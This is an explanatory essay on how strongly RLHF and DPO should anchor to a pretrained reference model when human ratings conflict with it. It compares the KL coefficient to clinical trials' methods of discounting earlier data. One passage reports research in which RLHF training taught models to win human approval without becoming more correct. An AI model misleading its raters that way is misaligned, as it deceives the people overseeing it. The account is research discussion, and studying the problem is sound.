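# When fine-tuning should trust a pretrained model over conflicting human feedback

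## The pretrained model and the human ratings used to change it

Developers first train a conversational language model to predict text from a very large body of writing, then adjust it with a much smaller set of human judgements about which answers are better. The adjustment usually includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The size of this penalty matters mainly when the judgements conflict with the earlier model, because it then determines which of them the finished model follows.

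A model asked for the capital of Vanuatu might answer "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville", which is wrong, or "I'm not certain, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila", which is right. Both sentences come from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how far people rely on answers that sound sure or unsure. Suppose that a rater who has never looked up the capital prefers the wrong answer, while the pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong one 40%. (These percentages are illustrative and leave out every other answer.) Training on the rating makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer, and the penalty counteracts that change.

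Studies of real ratings show how this conflict can arise. Zhou and colleagues searched the comparison data behind an open-source scoring model and found that raters chose hedged answers 8% less often than emphatic ones. The original versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 hedged more often than they stressed certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback stressed certainty more often. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer either assertively or cautiously and found that crowdworkers overlooked more of the factual errors in the assertive answers. The 8% difference is small, and hedged answers can also be wrong, but some raters will favor a false claim because of its confident tone.

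### From predicting text to comparing answers

Pretraining uses text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in an answer gives the answer's probability, and the logarithm of that product is its log-probability. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained on human feedback is called a base model.

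The pretrained model's probabilities reflect how likely a piece of text is, which is at best a rough guide to whether it is true. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. Developers may want the model to recognise the misconception, but they do not want an assistant that asserts it half the time.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good replies to a set of prompts and the model trains on them with the same next-token method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI. SFT used about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of a further set of prompts, which was part of a comparison dataset of 33,000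 prompts. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

Pretraining uses far more data than preference training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese project that pretrained its models on about 12 trillion tokens, then used 154,561 preference pairs for the smaller of the two. Raters are no longer always people, and in this project an AI judge scored the answers in those pairs. The counts alone don't show which source deserves more trust, because very few of the tokens bear on any particular question, whereas each pair bears directly on what somebody wanted from an answer.

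To turn pairs into something a model can train on, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. Every answer has a hidden score r, the reward, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. A reward model is a language model that outputs the score r, a single number, instead of text. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over all the pairs, where A is the preferred answer. It then scores answers during training in place of the raters, who could never score them all.

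The formula allows for inconsistent raters, but it has no term for raters who are consistently mistaken. If raters lean towards a confident tone, the fitted reward will be higher for confident replies. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with only an opening phrase as the reply. Emphatic openings received an average reward of 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Putting that gap of 2.68 into the Bradley-Terry formula (a calculation they did not make) gives a 94% chance that the emphatic opening is preferred. That preference is much stronger than the 8% tilt in the human data, although the two tests used different material, so the comparison is inexact.

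### The penalty and the coefficient β

The last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Without a constraint, this training tends to go wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, expected it to end in incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty from the score for departing from a fixed earlier model. That fixed model is the reference model, and whatever keeps the new model near it is the anchor. As of 2026, most RLHF implementations use this kind of penalty, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

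The penalty measures distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the new model gives an answer y, and ρ(y) for the probability under the reference model. Then

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers. In words, it is the average log-ratio of new to old probability, over the answers the new model would itself produce. It is zero when the two models match.

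Suppose the reference model gives Port Vila 60% and Luganville 40%, and training moves the new model to 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) = −0.22 + 0.55, or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. If the reference model had given Luganville only 1%, moving it to 80% would produce a divergence of about 3.19, nearly ten times as large. The anchor therefore has the strongest effect against answers that the reference model gave almost no probability.

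The full objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give it, is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π‖ρ)

where β, the KL coefficient, sets the strength of the anchor. If the reward model scores the Luganville answer 1 and the Port Vila answer 0, the move from 40% to 80% gains 0.4 in expected reward and costs 0.33β. It beats staying put as long as β is below about 1.2. At higher values a smaller move still pays, so a strong anchor dilutes the rating without ever quite cancelling it.

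Ziegler and colleagues gave practical reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs varied and keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the writing coherent and on topic, which they had not asked raters to judge. Rafailov and colleagues also cited diversity and the limited range of text on which the reward model is valid. The penalty favours the reference model's answers, but none of these reasons is that the reference model has better information about the right answer.

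Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution of the objective, which reweights the reference model's probabilities by the reward, and solve it for the reward instead. The reward of an answer turns out to be β × log(π(y)/ρ(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so drops out of any comparison. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the two models and the pairs:

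loss = −log σ( β × ( log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B)) ) )

The reference model enters only through the reference margin, log ρ(A) − log ρ(B), which is its log-probability for the preferred answer A minus that for the rejected answer B. When the margin is negative, the reference model gives the rejected answer more probability, and the pair is called a conflict pair. The Vanuatu pair is a conflict pair, with a margin of log 0.4 − log 0.6, or about −0.41.

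Although β multiplies the term that rewards movement in this loss, a larger β means a stronger anchor because a smaller movement is enough to account for the rating, so the pressure to move further fades sooner. In the same example, going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds on Luganville by six. With β at 0.5, the formula then gives the rater's choice a probability of 71%. With β at 0.1, reaching 71% requires multiplying the odds by six to the fifth power, or 7,776.

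The choice of β varies widely. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.5, while *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tried values from 0.1 to 5 on pairs that a model had labelled for itself. At 0.1, the paper's standard value, the trained model solved 5.06% of test problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with β at 5, solved 13.56%. The paper suggests noisy labels as the likely explanation. Even the best DPO run did worse than supervised fine-tuning, so the high β may mostly have limited the damage by keeping the model close to its starting point.

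On the usual scale, a larger coefficient means a stronger anchor, but some sources report the reciprocal. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) does this, so its β of 20 corresponds to 0.05 on the usual scale, a very weak anchor.

### The reference model is seldom the base model

The KL penalty keeps the model being fine-tuned close to a reference model, which is usually not the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments did use a pretrained model that had only learned to predict text. Ouyang and colleagues instead used the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, and most later work has followed them. Lambert notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

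By then the reference model has already been trained on some human judgements, occasionally from the same people whose ratings are used next. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of what a fixed data budget can achieve, the SFT stage trains the model on the preferred answer from each preference pair, and the resulting model is then the reference for DPO on the same pairs. If the Luganville answer is in that set, the reference model has trained on it before the penalty applies. The pair might then no longer be a conflict pair, even though the model has learned nothing about Vanuatu.

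The difference also affects how far a model's probabilities can be trusted as evidence. A model is calibrated when about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect base models to be calibrated on many questions, but finds no such reason for models after RLHF or DPO. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their fine-tuned counterparts on 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, and the fine-tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many. In the model family that the study followed stage by stage, supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed the spread of probabilities before preference training began. A result about base models therefore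 may not hold for the model that most penalties are meant to preserve.

### Two fallible sources

In statistics, the prior is the probability of each hypothesis before new data arrive, and the likelihood is how probable those data would be if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the updated probability. Suppose the prior odds are 3 to 2 that the capital is Port Vila rather than Luganville, and a rater is three times as likely to choose Luganville if it is the capital than if Port Vila is. The odds become 3 to 6, and the probability of Port Vila falls from 60% to about 33%. This calculation gives the prior full weight. Medical statisticians who reuse earlier trials often add a factor that reduces the prior's weight, and β plays a comparable part in fine-tuning.

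How much to discount the ratings depends on what kind of error each source makes. Variance, the scatter that comes from having limited data, shrinks as data accumulate, but bias, which is error in a consistent direction, remains. If 101 raters judge independently and each has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a confident tone misleads them, so that each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can produce this kind of shared bias, and that checks on whether raters agree will then miss it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in a particular direction.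 Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Like human ratings, the pretrained model has both random error and bias, but in different proportions. Training on trillions of tokens leaves little random error on common topics and plenty on obscure ones, while widespread misconceptions in the text create bias that more text of the same kind won't remove. Human feedback can correct such faults. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text. Human feedback can also introduce new faults. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely raising correctness.

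In the Vanuatu example, with a reward gap of one point, we can solve the objective exactly by hand. If β is below about 2.5, the finished model gives most of its probability to Luganville, as the rater wanted. Above that, Port Vila keeps the majority. The objective doesn't include any information about which city is actually the capital. Since β determines whether the reference model or the rater prevails, and either can be wrong, the question is how large β should be on a conflict pair.

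## How medical statisticians discount data from earlier trials

Medical statisticians face a similar choice when an earlier trial is relevant to a new one. A randomised trial compares patients who receive a new drug with a control group who receive a placebo or the usual treatment. If an earlier trial gave the usual treatment to similar patients, analysts can add those results to the new control group and estimate its response more precisely. They call this borrowing. Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research*, note that borrowing can cut costs considerably, and that without it researchers may be unable to answer their question in some studies of children.

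Earlier patients may differ from new ones in ways that nobody recorded. In *From priors to performance*, Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026) give the example of clinicians who become more skilled with the standard treatment over the years, so today's control patients do better than those in the earlier trial.

Suppose that 30 of 100 control patients responded to treatment in earlier trials, compared with 20 of 40 in the new trial. (These numbers are invented, and none of the calculations with them in this section come from a published source.) Pooling the two groups gives a response rate of 50 of 140, or 36%. If the true rate among today's patients is 50%, that estimate is 14 points too low, which makes any drug compared with it look better than it is. If another 40 patients took a drug with no effect and also had a true response rate of 50%, the pooled analysis would on average show a 14-point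 benefit.

Declaring a useless drug effective is a false positive, or type I error. The usual limit on the rate of these errors is 2.5% for a one-sided test, which tests only for benefit. Pooling in the 100 earlier patients raises the rate in this example to about 35%, based on a normal approximation. If the earlier patients had done better than today's, the bias would be in the opposite direction and the trial would miss drugs that work.

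### What the US regulator asks for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted borrowing data from earlier trials in some approvals. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, which is meant to prevent further *C. difficile* infections in people with recurrent infection, based on an analysis that formally included an earlier trial of the same product. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes its current thinking.

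Under the draft, companies should set the prior before the trial and justify borrowing from earlier data by showing that the data are relevant and that it would be difficult to do without them. They should search systematically for evidence, including evidence that the drug does not work, and explain why they left out any source. They should also simulate prior-data conflict, meaning new data that would be surprising if the prior were right, across a range of cases that includes a drug with no effect. After the trial, they should report how far the prior and the data disagreed and what the results would have been with more or less borrowing.

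The FDA also explains why full borrowing is rarely acceptable. When a drug works in adults, the adult results alone would often meet the criteria for success in children, whatever the trial in children found. The FDA therefore expects some discount, but its draft doesn't prescribe an amount or a single method.

### Pooling and fixed discounts

The simplest method is test-then-pool. The analyst first tests whether the old and new response rates differ, then estimates the rate as

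- new responders / new patients, if the test finds a difference
- all responders / all patients, if it does not.

In the example, the test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so at a 5% cutoff the analyst discards the earlier trial and reports 50%. If 18 of the 40 new patients had responded instead of 20, the test would have found no significant difference. The analyst would then have pooled the trials, and the estimate would have dropped 16 points to 34% (48 of 140). The test is also unlikely to detect a real difference when the new trial is small, so this method tends to pool the data when there are too few new patients to correct the earlier result.

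The power prior avoids the cliff by counting every earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. Writing θ for the response rate and L(θ | old data) for the likelihood of the earlier results, it is

prior(θ) ∝ L(θ | old data)^a0 × π0(θ)

where π0 is a vague initial prior and a0, the discounting parameter, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the earlier data vanish. At 1 they count in full, as in ordinary Bayesian updating.

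For response rates the calculation is simple. A Beta(a, b) distribution is a prior that carries about as much information as a responders and b non-responders already seen, and its mean is a / (a + b). New patients simply add to the two counts. Starting from the flat prior Beta(1, 1), the estimate in the example is

(1 + 30 × a0 + 20) / (2 + 100 × a0 + 40)

which gives 50% at a0 = 0, 43.5% at a0 = 0.2 and 35.9% at a0 = 1. A discount of four fifths has still moved the estimate almost halfway to the fully pooled figure, because there were so many more earlier patients. For the useless drug above, the false-positive rate at a0 = 0.2 is about 8%.

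Statisticians can express this influence as an effective sample size, the number of new observations that would carry as much information as the prior. For a power prior it is roughly a0 times the number of earlier patients, as Chen and colleagues note, so a0 = 0.2 here adds the equivalent of 20 patients to a control group of 40. The FDA prefers this measure to raw parameters such as a0, which mean different things in different models. It also warns that the effective sample size can exceed the number of earlier patients if outcomes vary more in the new population. When the discount depends on the data, the effective sample size changes as results come in, and analysts need to recalculate it at the end.

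With a fixed a0, the discount is the same whatever the new trial's results. The prior would carry the weight of 20 patients whether 12 of the 40 new patients had responded, the same response rate as in the earlier trial, or all 40 had.

### Discounts that depend on the new data

Dynamic borrowing covers methods that give earlier data less weight the more it disagrees with new data. One way to get there is to treat a0 as unknown and estimate it along with the response rate. This is the normalised power prior:

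prior(θ, a0) ∝ [ L(θ | old data)^a0 × π0(θ) / Z(a0) ] × πA(a0)

Here πA is a prior on a0, often flat, and Z(a0) is the integral of L(θ | old data)^a0 × π0(θ) over all values of θ. Dividing by Z(a0) makes the part in square brackets a proper probability distribution for every a0. Chen and colleagues explain that if an analyst skips this division, the prior on a0 depends on the earlier data, and a prior meant to be neutral may favour particular values.

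In the example, a flat prior on a0 has an average of 0.5. After 20 of 40 new patients respond, the average falls to about 0.38, and the estimated response rate is about 42%. The drop in a0 is modest given that the two trials' response rates differ by 20 percentage points. One pair of trials provides little information about how much to trust the earlier one, so the estimate of a0 still depends heavily on its prior.

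Other methods model the difference between the trials directly. They usually work with log-odds, log(θ / (1 − θ)), on which the gap between 30% and 50% is 0.85. The commensurate prior centres the new parameter on the old one:

θ_new ~ Normal(θ_old, 1/κ)

The precision κ measures how closely the two log-odds should agree, and has its own prior. Chen and colleagues use a "spike" near κ = 200, which encourages heavy borrowing, and a "slab" of values mostly below 3, which encourages little. A real gap of 0.85 would be unremarkable at κ = 1, but at κ = 200 the log-odds should typically differ by only about 0.07, so such a gap would shift belief towards the slab.

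The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior treats each trial's parameter as a draw from a common distribution:

θ_old, θ_new ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The analyst fits this model to the earlier trials and uses its prediction for the next trial as the prior. The heterogeneity τ is the spread between trials, and a larger τ means less borrowing. With several earlier trials, the data show how much such trials tend to vary. With only one, τ rests on the analyst's assumption, and Röver and Friede (2025), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, work out what follows. If the earlier estimate is y with standard error s, and the prior on μ is flat, then for a given τ

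θ_new ~ Normal(y, s² + 2τ²)

A power prior weights the earlier trial's data by a0, which gives it variance s²/a0, where s² is the variance of the earlier trial's estimate. A hierarchical model in which true effects vary between trials with variance τ² gives a prior with variance s² + 2τ². The two priors are identical when a0 = 1 / (1 + 2τ²/s²), so a statistician can calculate a0 from a judgement about how much trials differ.

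The equivalence holds only for one size of earlier trial. In the example, s² on the log-odds scale is 1/30 + 1/70, or 0.048, so a0 = 0.2 corresponds to a τ of about 0.31. If the earlier trial had been ten times larger, with 300 responders among 1,000 patients, a power prior with a0 still at 0.2 would count them as 200 new patients, outweighing the 40 actual ones. A MAP prior with τ still at 0.31 would count them as about 24, and could never count them as more than 25 however large the earlier trial was. Anyone who expects the two populations to differ should find the MAP prior more sensible, because adding patients to the earlier trial shrinks s² but does not make the populations more alike, so 2τ² stays the same.

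In practice, statisticians give τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across trials, its own prior, usually spread over a range of values. Averaging over that range gives the meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior heavier tails than a normal distribution, so when the new data conflict strongly with the earlier trials, the new data dominate the estimate.

Röver and Friede apply this to a 20-patient trial of ramipril for Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. Observational data on 70 other patients suggested that the drug roughly halved the rate of progression (a hazard ratio of 0.53), and the trial's own estimate was almost the same, at 0.51. With a moderate assumption about τ, the 70 patients counted as about 26. Including them narrowed the trial's uncertainty interval to 67% of its original width, which would otherwise have required 24 extra patients. The combined interval still ran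 from 0.19 to 1.39, so it didn't rule out the drug having no effect. Halving the assumed scale of τ raised the effective sample size of the observational data to about 46, and doubling the scale reduced it to 13.

### The robust mixture and its changing weight

A more direct protection is to allow openly for the possibility that the earlier data are irrelevant. The robust MAP prior mixes two components:

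prior(θ) = w × MAP(θ) + (1 − w) × vague(θ)

The FDA describes w as the probability that the earlier source applies. Holzhauer and Weber, in *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach*, call this the de facto standard in practice. When new data arrive, Bayes' theorem updates each component separately and also updates the weight:

w_new = w × m_old / ( w × m_old + (1 − w) × m_vague )

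Each m is the probability of the new results under a component, before anyone saw them, so the weight moves towards the component that predicted them better.

To apply this to the example, take the earlier trial's own posterior, Beta(31, 71), as the first component, in place of a MAP prior built from several trials. The vague component is the flat Beta(1, 1), and w starts at 0.8. The flat component gives each of the 41 possible counts, from 0 to 40 responders, the same probability of 1/41, or 0.0244. The earlier data predict about 12 responders and give exactly 20 a probability of 0.0097. Then

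w_new = 0.8 × 0.0097 / (0.8 × 0.0097 + 0.2 × 0.0244) ≈ 0.61

The estimate is 0.61 times the fully pooled 35.9% plus 0.39 times the unpooled 50%, or about 41%. Other results from the new trial would have changed the weight far more:

| New patients responding | Weight on earlier data, starting at 0.8 | Estimated response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 (30%) | 0.95 | 30% |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.61 | 41% |
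| 28 of 40 (70%) | 0.002 | 69% |

The mixture handles agreement and obvious conflict well. With a gap of 20 points, which falls between the two, the earlier trial keeps most of its weight, because a component that spreads its probability over every possible result predicts none of them well. Holzhauer and Weber also find that the robust MAP prior performs less well under moderate conflict. They prefer a model with an explicit term for how far earlier trials as a group differ from new ones. They add that conflict is a matter of degree, since a small trial can produce odd results by chance.

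The results also depend on the width and centre of the vague component. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, study outcomes measured on a continuous scale, where this component can be as wide as the analyst likes. A very wide component gives almost no probability to any particular result, so the earlier data keep a high weight even when they are badly wrong, an effect known as Lindley's paradox. One common remedy is a component that carries only as much information as one patient's data. With some choices of centre, the average squared error can grow without limit as the conflict between the earlier and new data grows.

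The weight in the example is also sensitive to the choice of prior. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard vague prior, but it puts more probability near 0% and 100% than the flat prior does. Using it would have given the earlier trial a weight of 0.70 instead of 0.61.

Two newer methods use the new outcomes to build the prior. With the elastic prior, statisticians measure how well the earlier and new data agree, then widen the informative prior according to a chosen function of that measure. With the self-adapting mixture prior, they set w by comparing how well the new data fit the earlier result with how well they fit a result that differs from it by enough to matter clinically.

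### False positives and the limits of borrowing

Dynamic methods borrow from earlier data when those data agree with the new data, and stop when they do not. Power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect. In *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved that in most standard settings, no method of borrowing, dynamic or not, can raise power if the false-positive rate must stay at its usual limit whatever the truth.

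For many common trial designs, borrowing from an earlier trial cannot improve the chance of detecting a real effect if the false-positive rate must stay within a set limit. The earlier results are already fixed when the new trial runs, so any borrowing method, however elaborate, amounts to a list of the new results that would count as success. For these designs, statisticians already know the best possible list for a given false-positive rate, which comes from the uniformly most powerful test. That test uses only the new data, so a borrowing method that stays within the same limit can at best match it.

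Their example is a trial of 40 children that succeeds if it shows a response rate above 20%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. The thresholds and the first two false-positive rates below are also theirs. The third rate and the chances of success follow from the binomial distribution.

| Analysis | Responders needed | False positives if the true rate is 20% | Chance of success if it is 30% |
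|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Power prior with a0 = 0.5; robust mixture with w = 0.5; hierarchical model | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Power prior with a0 estimated from the data; test-then-pool | 11 | 16% | 69% |

Borrowing from the adult data only reduced the number of children who had to respond by one or two. An analyst with no adult data could have reduced it by the same amount and got the same false positive rates and power. When Kopp-Schneider and colleagues made the probability cutoffs stricter to bring false positives back under 5%, these methods again needed 13 responders, and the gain in power disappeared.

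They also tried an artificial rule that borrowed from a larger adult trial (30 responders among 100) only when the two response rates matched exactly. When they held that rule to the limit, 12 responders absurdly counted as success, while 13, 14 or 15 did not.

The adaptive power prior produced more false positives than the fixed one. It borrowed the adult data in full whenever between 9 and 16 children responded, and the cutoff between success and failure falls inside that range. Adapting to conflict protects against large disagreements, but an adult rate of 30% and a true rate of 20% in children are too close to tell apart reliably with 40 patients.

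Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, found much the same pattern in simulations built on six real drugs. One case was botox for stiffness in the legs, where the estimated effect was 0.20 on a clinical scale in adults and 0.10 in children. Borrowing generally raised both power and the false-positive rate. To compare methods fairly, they followed Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, and set the false-positive rate of the no-borrowing analysis to match that of the borrowing method. With the rates matched, the differences in power were usually small, with occasional gains and some larger losses for adaptive procedures.

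Borrowing helped more with estimation, reducing average squared error when the old and new effects agreed, though the benefit faded as they diverged. Commensurate priors with well-chosen settings balanced accuracy and robustness best, while test-then-pool often did badly. The power prior with a fixed discount was competitive even though it does not adapt.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2019) argue for giving up strict control of false positives when trials borrow from earlier data, and say that the key question is whether the prior information deserves trust. They point to epilepsy trials in which the FDA accepted historical controls even though the false-positive rate could in principle reach 100%. Members of the same group later proposed a way to limit the increase in false positives. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and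 colleagues, 2025) ties the extra false positives and lost power that a design allows to the conflict observed between the earlier and current data.

The FDA goes further and advises against using the rise in false positives to measure borrowing. It argues in its draft that it is inconsistent to assume an effect in the prior and then judge that prior by assuming there is none. It also argues that dynamic methods borrow little when the results conflict with the prior. The children's trial weakens this second argument, because the borrowing there was heaviest where it did harm. If the prior fairly summarises what is known, the draft lets a company and the agency agree to judge success by the posterior probability that the drug works. An industry group has asked for clearer rules on when that applies, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*.

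Friede and Röver (2026) raise a more basic objection in their *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*. The calculation holds the earlier result fixed and lets the analyst set the true response rate to any value. But under the model, the earlier result came from that same true rate, so the two will rarely be far apart. In the example from Calderazzo and colleagues, a gap of more than about 0.77 between old and new control averages would already be suspicious. Friede and Röver argue that an analyst who fears such gaps should build them into the model, with heavier tails or an extra term for differences between trials, and leave the threshold for success unchanged.

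They object to calculations like the earlier one that gave a 35% false-positive rate for the useless drug. But a regulator has reason to want that calculation, because the earlier trial is over, its result is 30 of 100, and today's patients may well respond at 50%. Friede and Röver's advice would make the model account better for that possibility, but the 2019 proof also covers heavy-tailed priors, which change where the false positives occur without removing the trade-off.

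A partial exception arises when a trial has its own control group and borrows extra controls. Weru and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in which power rises while the false-positive rate falls below its limit. Suppose 50 of the 100 earlier patients had responded, matching a true rate of 50% today, and the new drug raises the rate to 75%. Pooling then raises power from about 67% to about 90%, by a normal approximation, and lowers the false-positive rate from 2.5% to about 1.6%. This gain occurs only when the earlier response rate is close to today's true rate. If today's rate is higher, the false-positive rate climbs again, so the method still doesn't keep it within the limit for every possible true rate.

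### The discount applies only to the earlier data

The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to the power a0 but always leaves the new likelihood at a power of 1. The mixture weight can reduce the earlier trial's influence almost to zero, but no weight does this to the new trial. The MAP prior treats both trials as draws from one distribution. Röver and Friede show that, for two trials and a flat prior on the mean, it gives the same estimates as a model in which the new trial measures the target directly and only the earlier one is biased.

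In drug trials, statisticians have good reason to trust the new trial's data over data from earlier trials. The question concerns patients like those in the new trial, and the investigators chose the treatment, the outcome and how to measure it. But the FDA lists accurate measurement among the things sound conclusions depend on, and none of the methods for discounting earlier data checks whether the new trial's measurements are accurate.

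Suppose the earlier trial was right and today's true rate is 30%, but the new trial's assessors counted 20 responders where there were 12. The robust mixture moves the estimate from 30% to 41%. If they had counted 28, the estimate would have moved to 69%, because the weight on the correct earlier data would have fallen to 0.002. The larger the error in the new data, the more completely the method discards the evidence against it, and enrolling more patients under the same assessors would speed this up. The results show how far apart the two trials are but not which one is wrong, and these methods assume from the start that it is the earlier one.

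## The KL coefficient as a discount on the pretrained model

A power prior gives the ratings full weight and adjusts the weight on the reference model, whereas the KL penalty keeps the reference model's probabilities at full weight and adjusts how heavily the ratings count. With matching settings, both methods make the same answer the most probable, but they can give it very different probabilities.

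### The best model under the penalty

For a single prompt, Rafailov and colleagues derive the exact solution behind DPO as follows. Dividing the objective, expected reward − β × KL(π‖ρ), by β does not move the maximum, and it lets us write everything under one logarithm:

−Σ π(y) × log( π(y) / ( ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The product ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) does not add up to 1 over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

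π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to maximise is now log Z − KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on the new model π, and the divergence is smallest when π matches π*, so the best model, or optimal policy, is π*. It has the form of a Gibbs distribution from statistical physics, where β corresponds to temperature.

In the Vanuatu example, the reference model assigns 40% probability to the wrong answer, Luganville, whose reward is one point higher than Port Vila's. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds on Luganville by e (about 2.7), which raises its probability to 64%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by e^10 (about 22,000), which raises the probability to 99.99%.

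The reference probability has an exponent of 1 in the formula, whatever the value of β. According to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), this training "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward". An answer with some probability under the reference model therefore keeps some after training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few different answers. The guarantee is weak in practice, since Port Vila keeps a probability of only 0.007% at β = 0.1.

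The formula covers DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty, but some newer methods combine the reward and the reference model differently. One is GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the rest. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO does not multiply the two sources together in this way, so the results below do not carry over to it directly.

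### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the solution has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the reference model ρ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. They wanted to explain why the penalty works. Without it, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

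The evidence in their derivation is an imagined observation that a text is "optimal". This observation has probability exp(r), so rewards must be zero or negative. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at β = 1 is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

A similar reading works for preference pairs, although Korbak and colleagues do not give it. Suppose we draw one of the two answers from the reference model, show both to a randomly chosen rater, and keep the drawn answer only if the rater prefers it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answers we keep follow π* at β = 1. To get π* at β = 0.1, we would keep the drawn answer only if ten independent raters all preferred it, so weakening the anchor to the reference model is equivalent to counting the same preference more times.

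Korbak and colleagues' derivation sets β to 1 and treats any other value as a rescaling of the reward. The Bayesian reading therefore fits every β equally well and cannot show which is right. They acknowledge that it offers little help with choosing settings like β.

Fine-tuning can fail because developers choose the wrong target distribution or because training misses the right one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of the second failure. Its toy models chose each token based only on the previous one, which made them too simple to match the target. When trained with β at 0.02, they produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but concentrated on very few of them. Their average distance from the target was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A model of the same type could have reached 0.36.

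### Splitting the penalty in two

To discount the reference model as a power prior would, we have to separate two things that the penalty does at once. The KL divergence splits as follows:

−KL(π‖ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) × log ρ(y)

H(π) = −Σ π(y) × log π(y) is the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The other term, the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, is the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the new model's answers. The usual penalty weights both by β. If the reference term has weight a and the entropy has weight t, the objective becomes

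expected reward + a × Σ π(y) × log ρ(y) + t × H(π)

The same steps as before, dividing by t instead of β, give

π*(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(a/t) × exp(r(y)/t)
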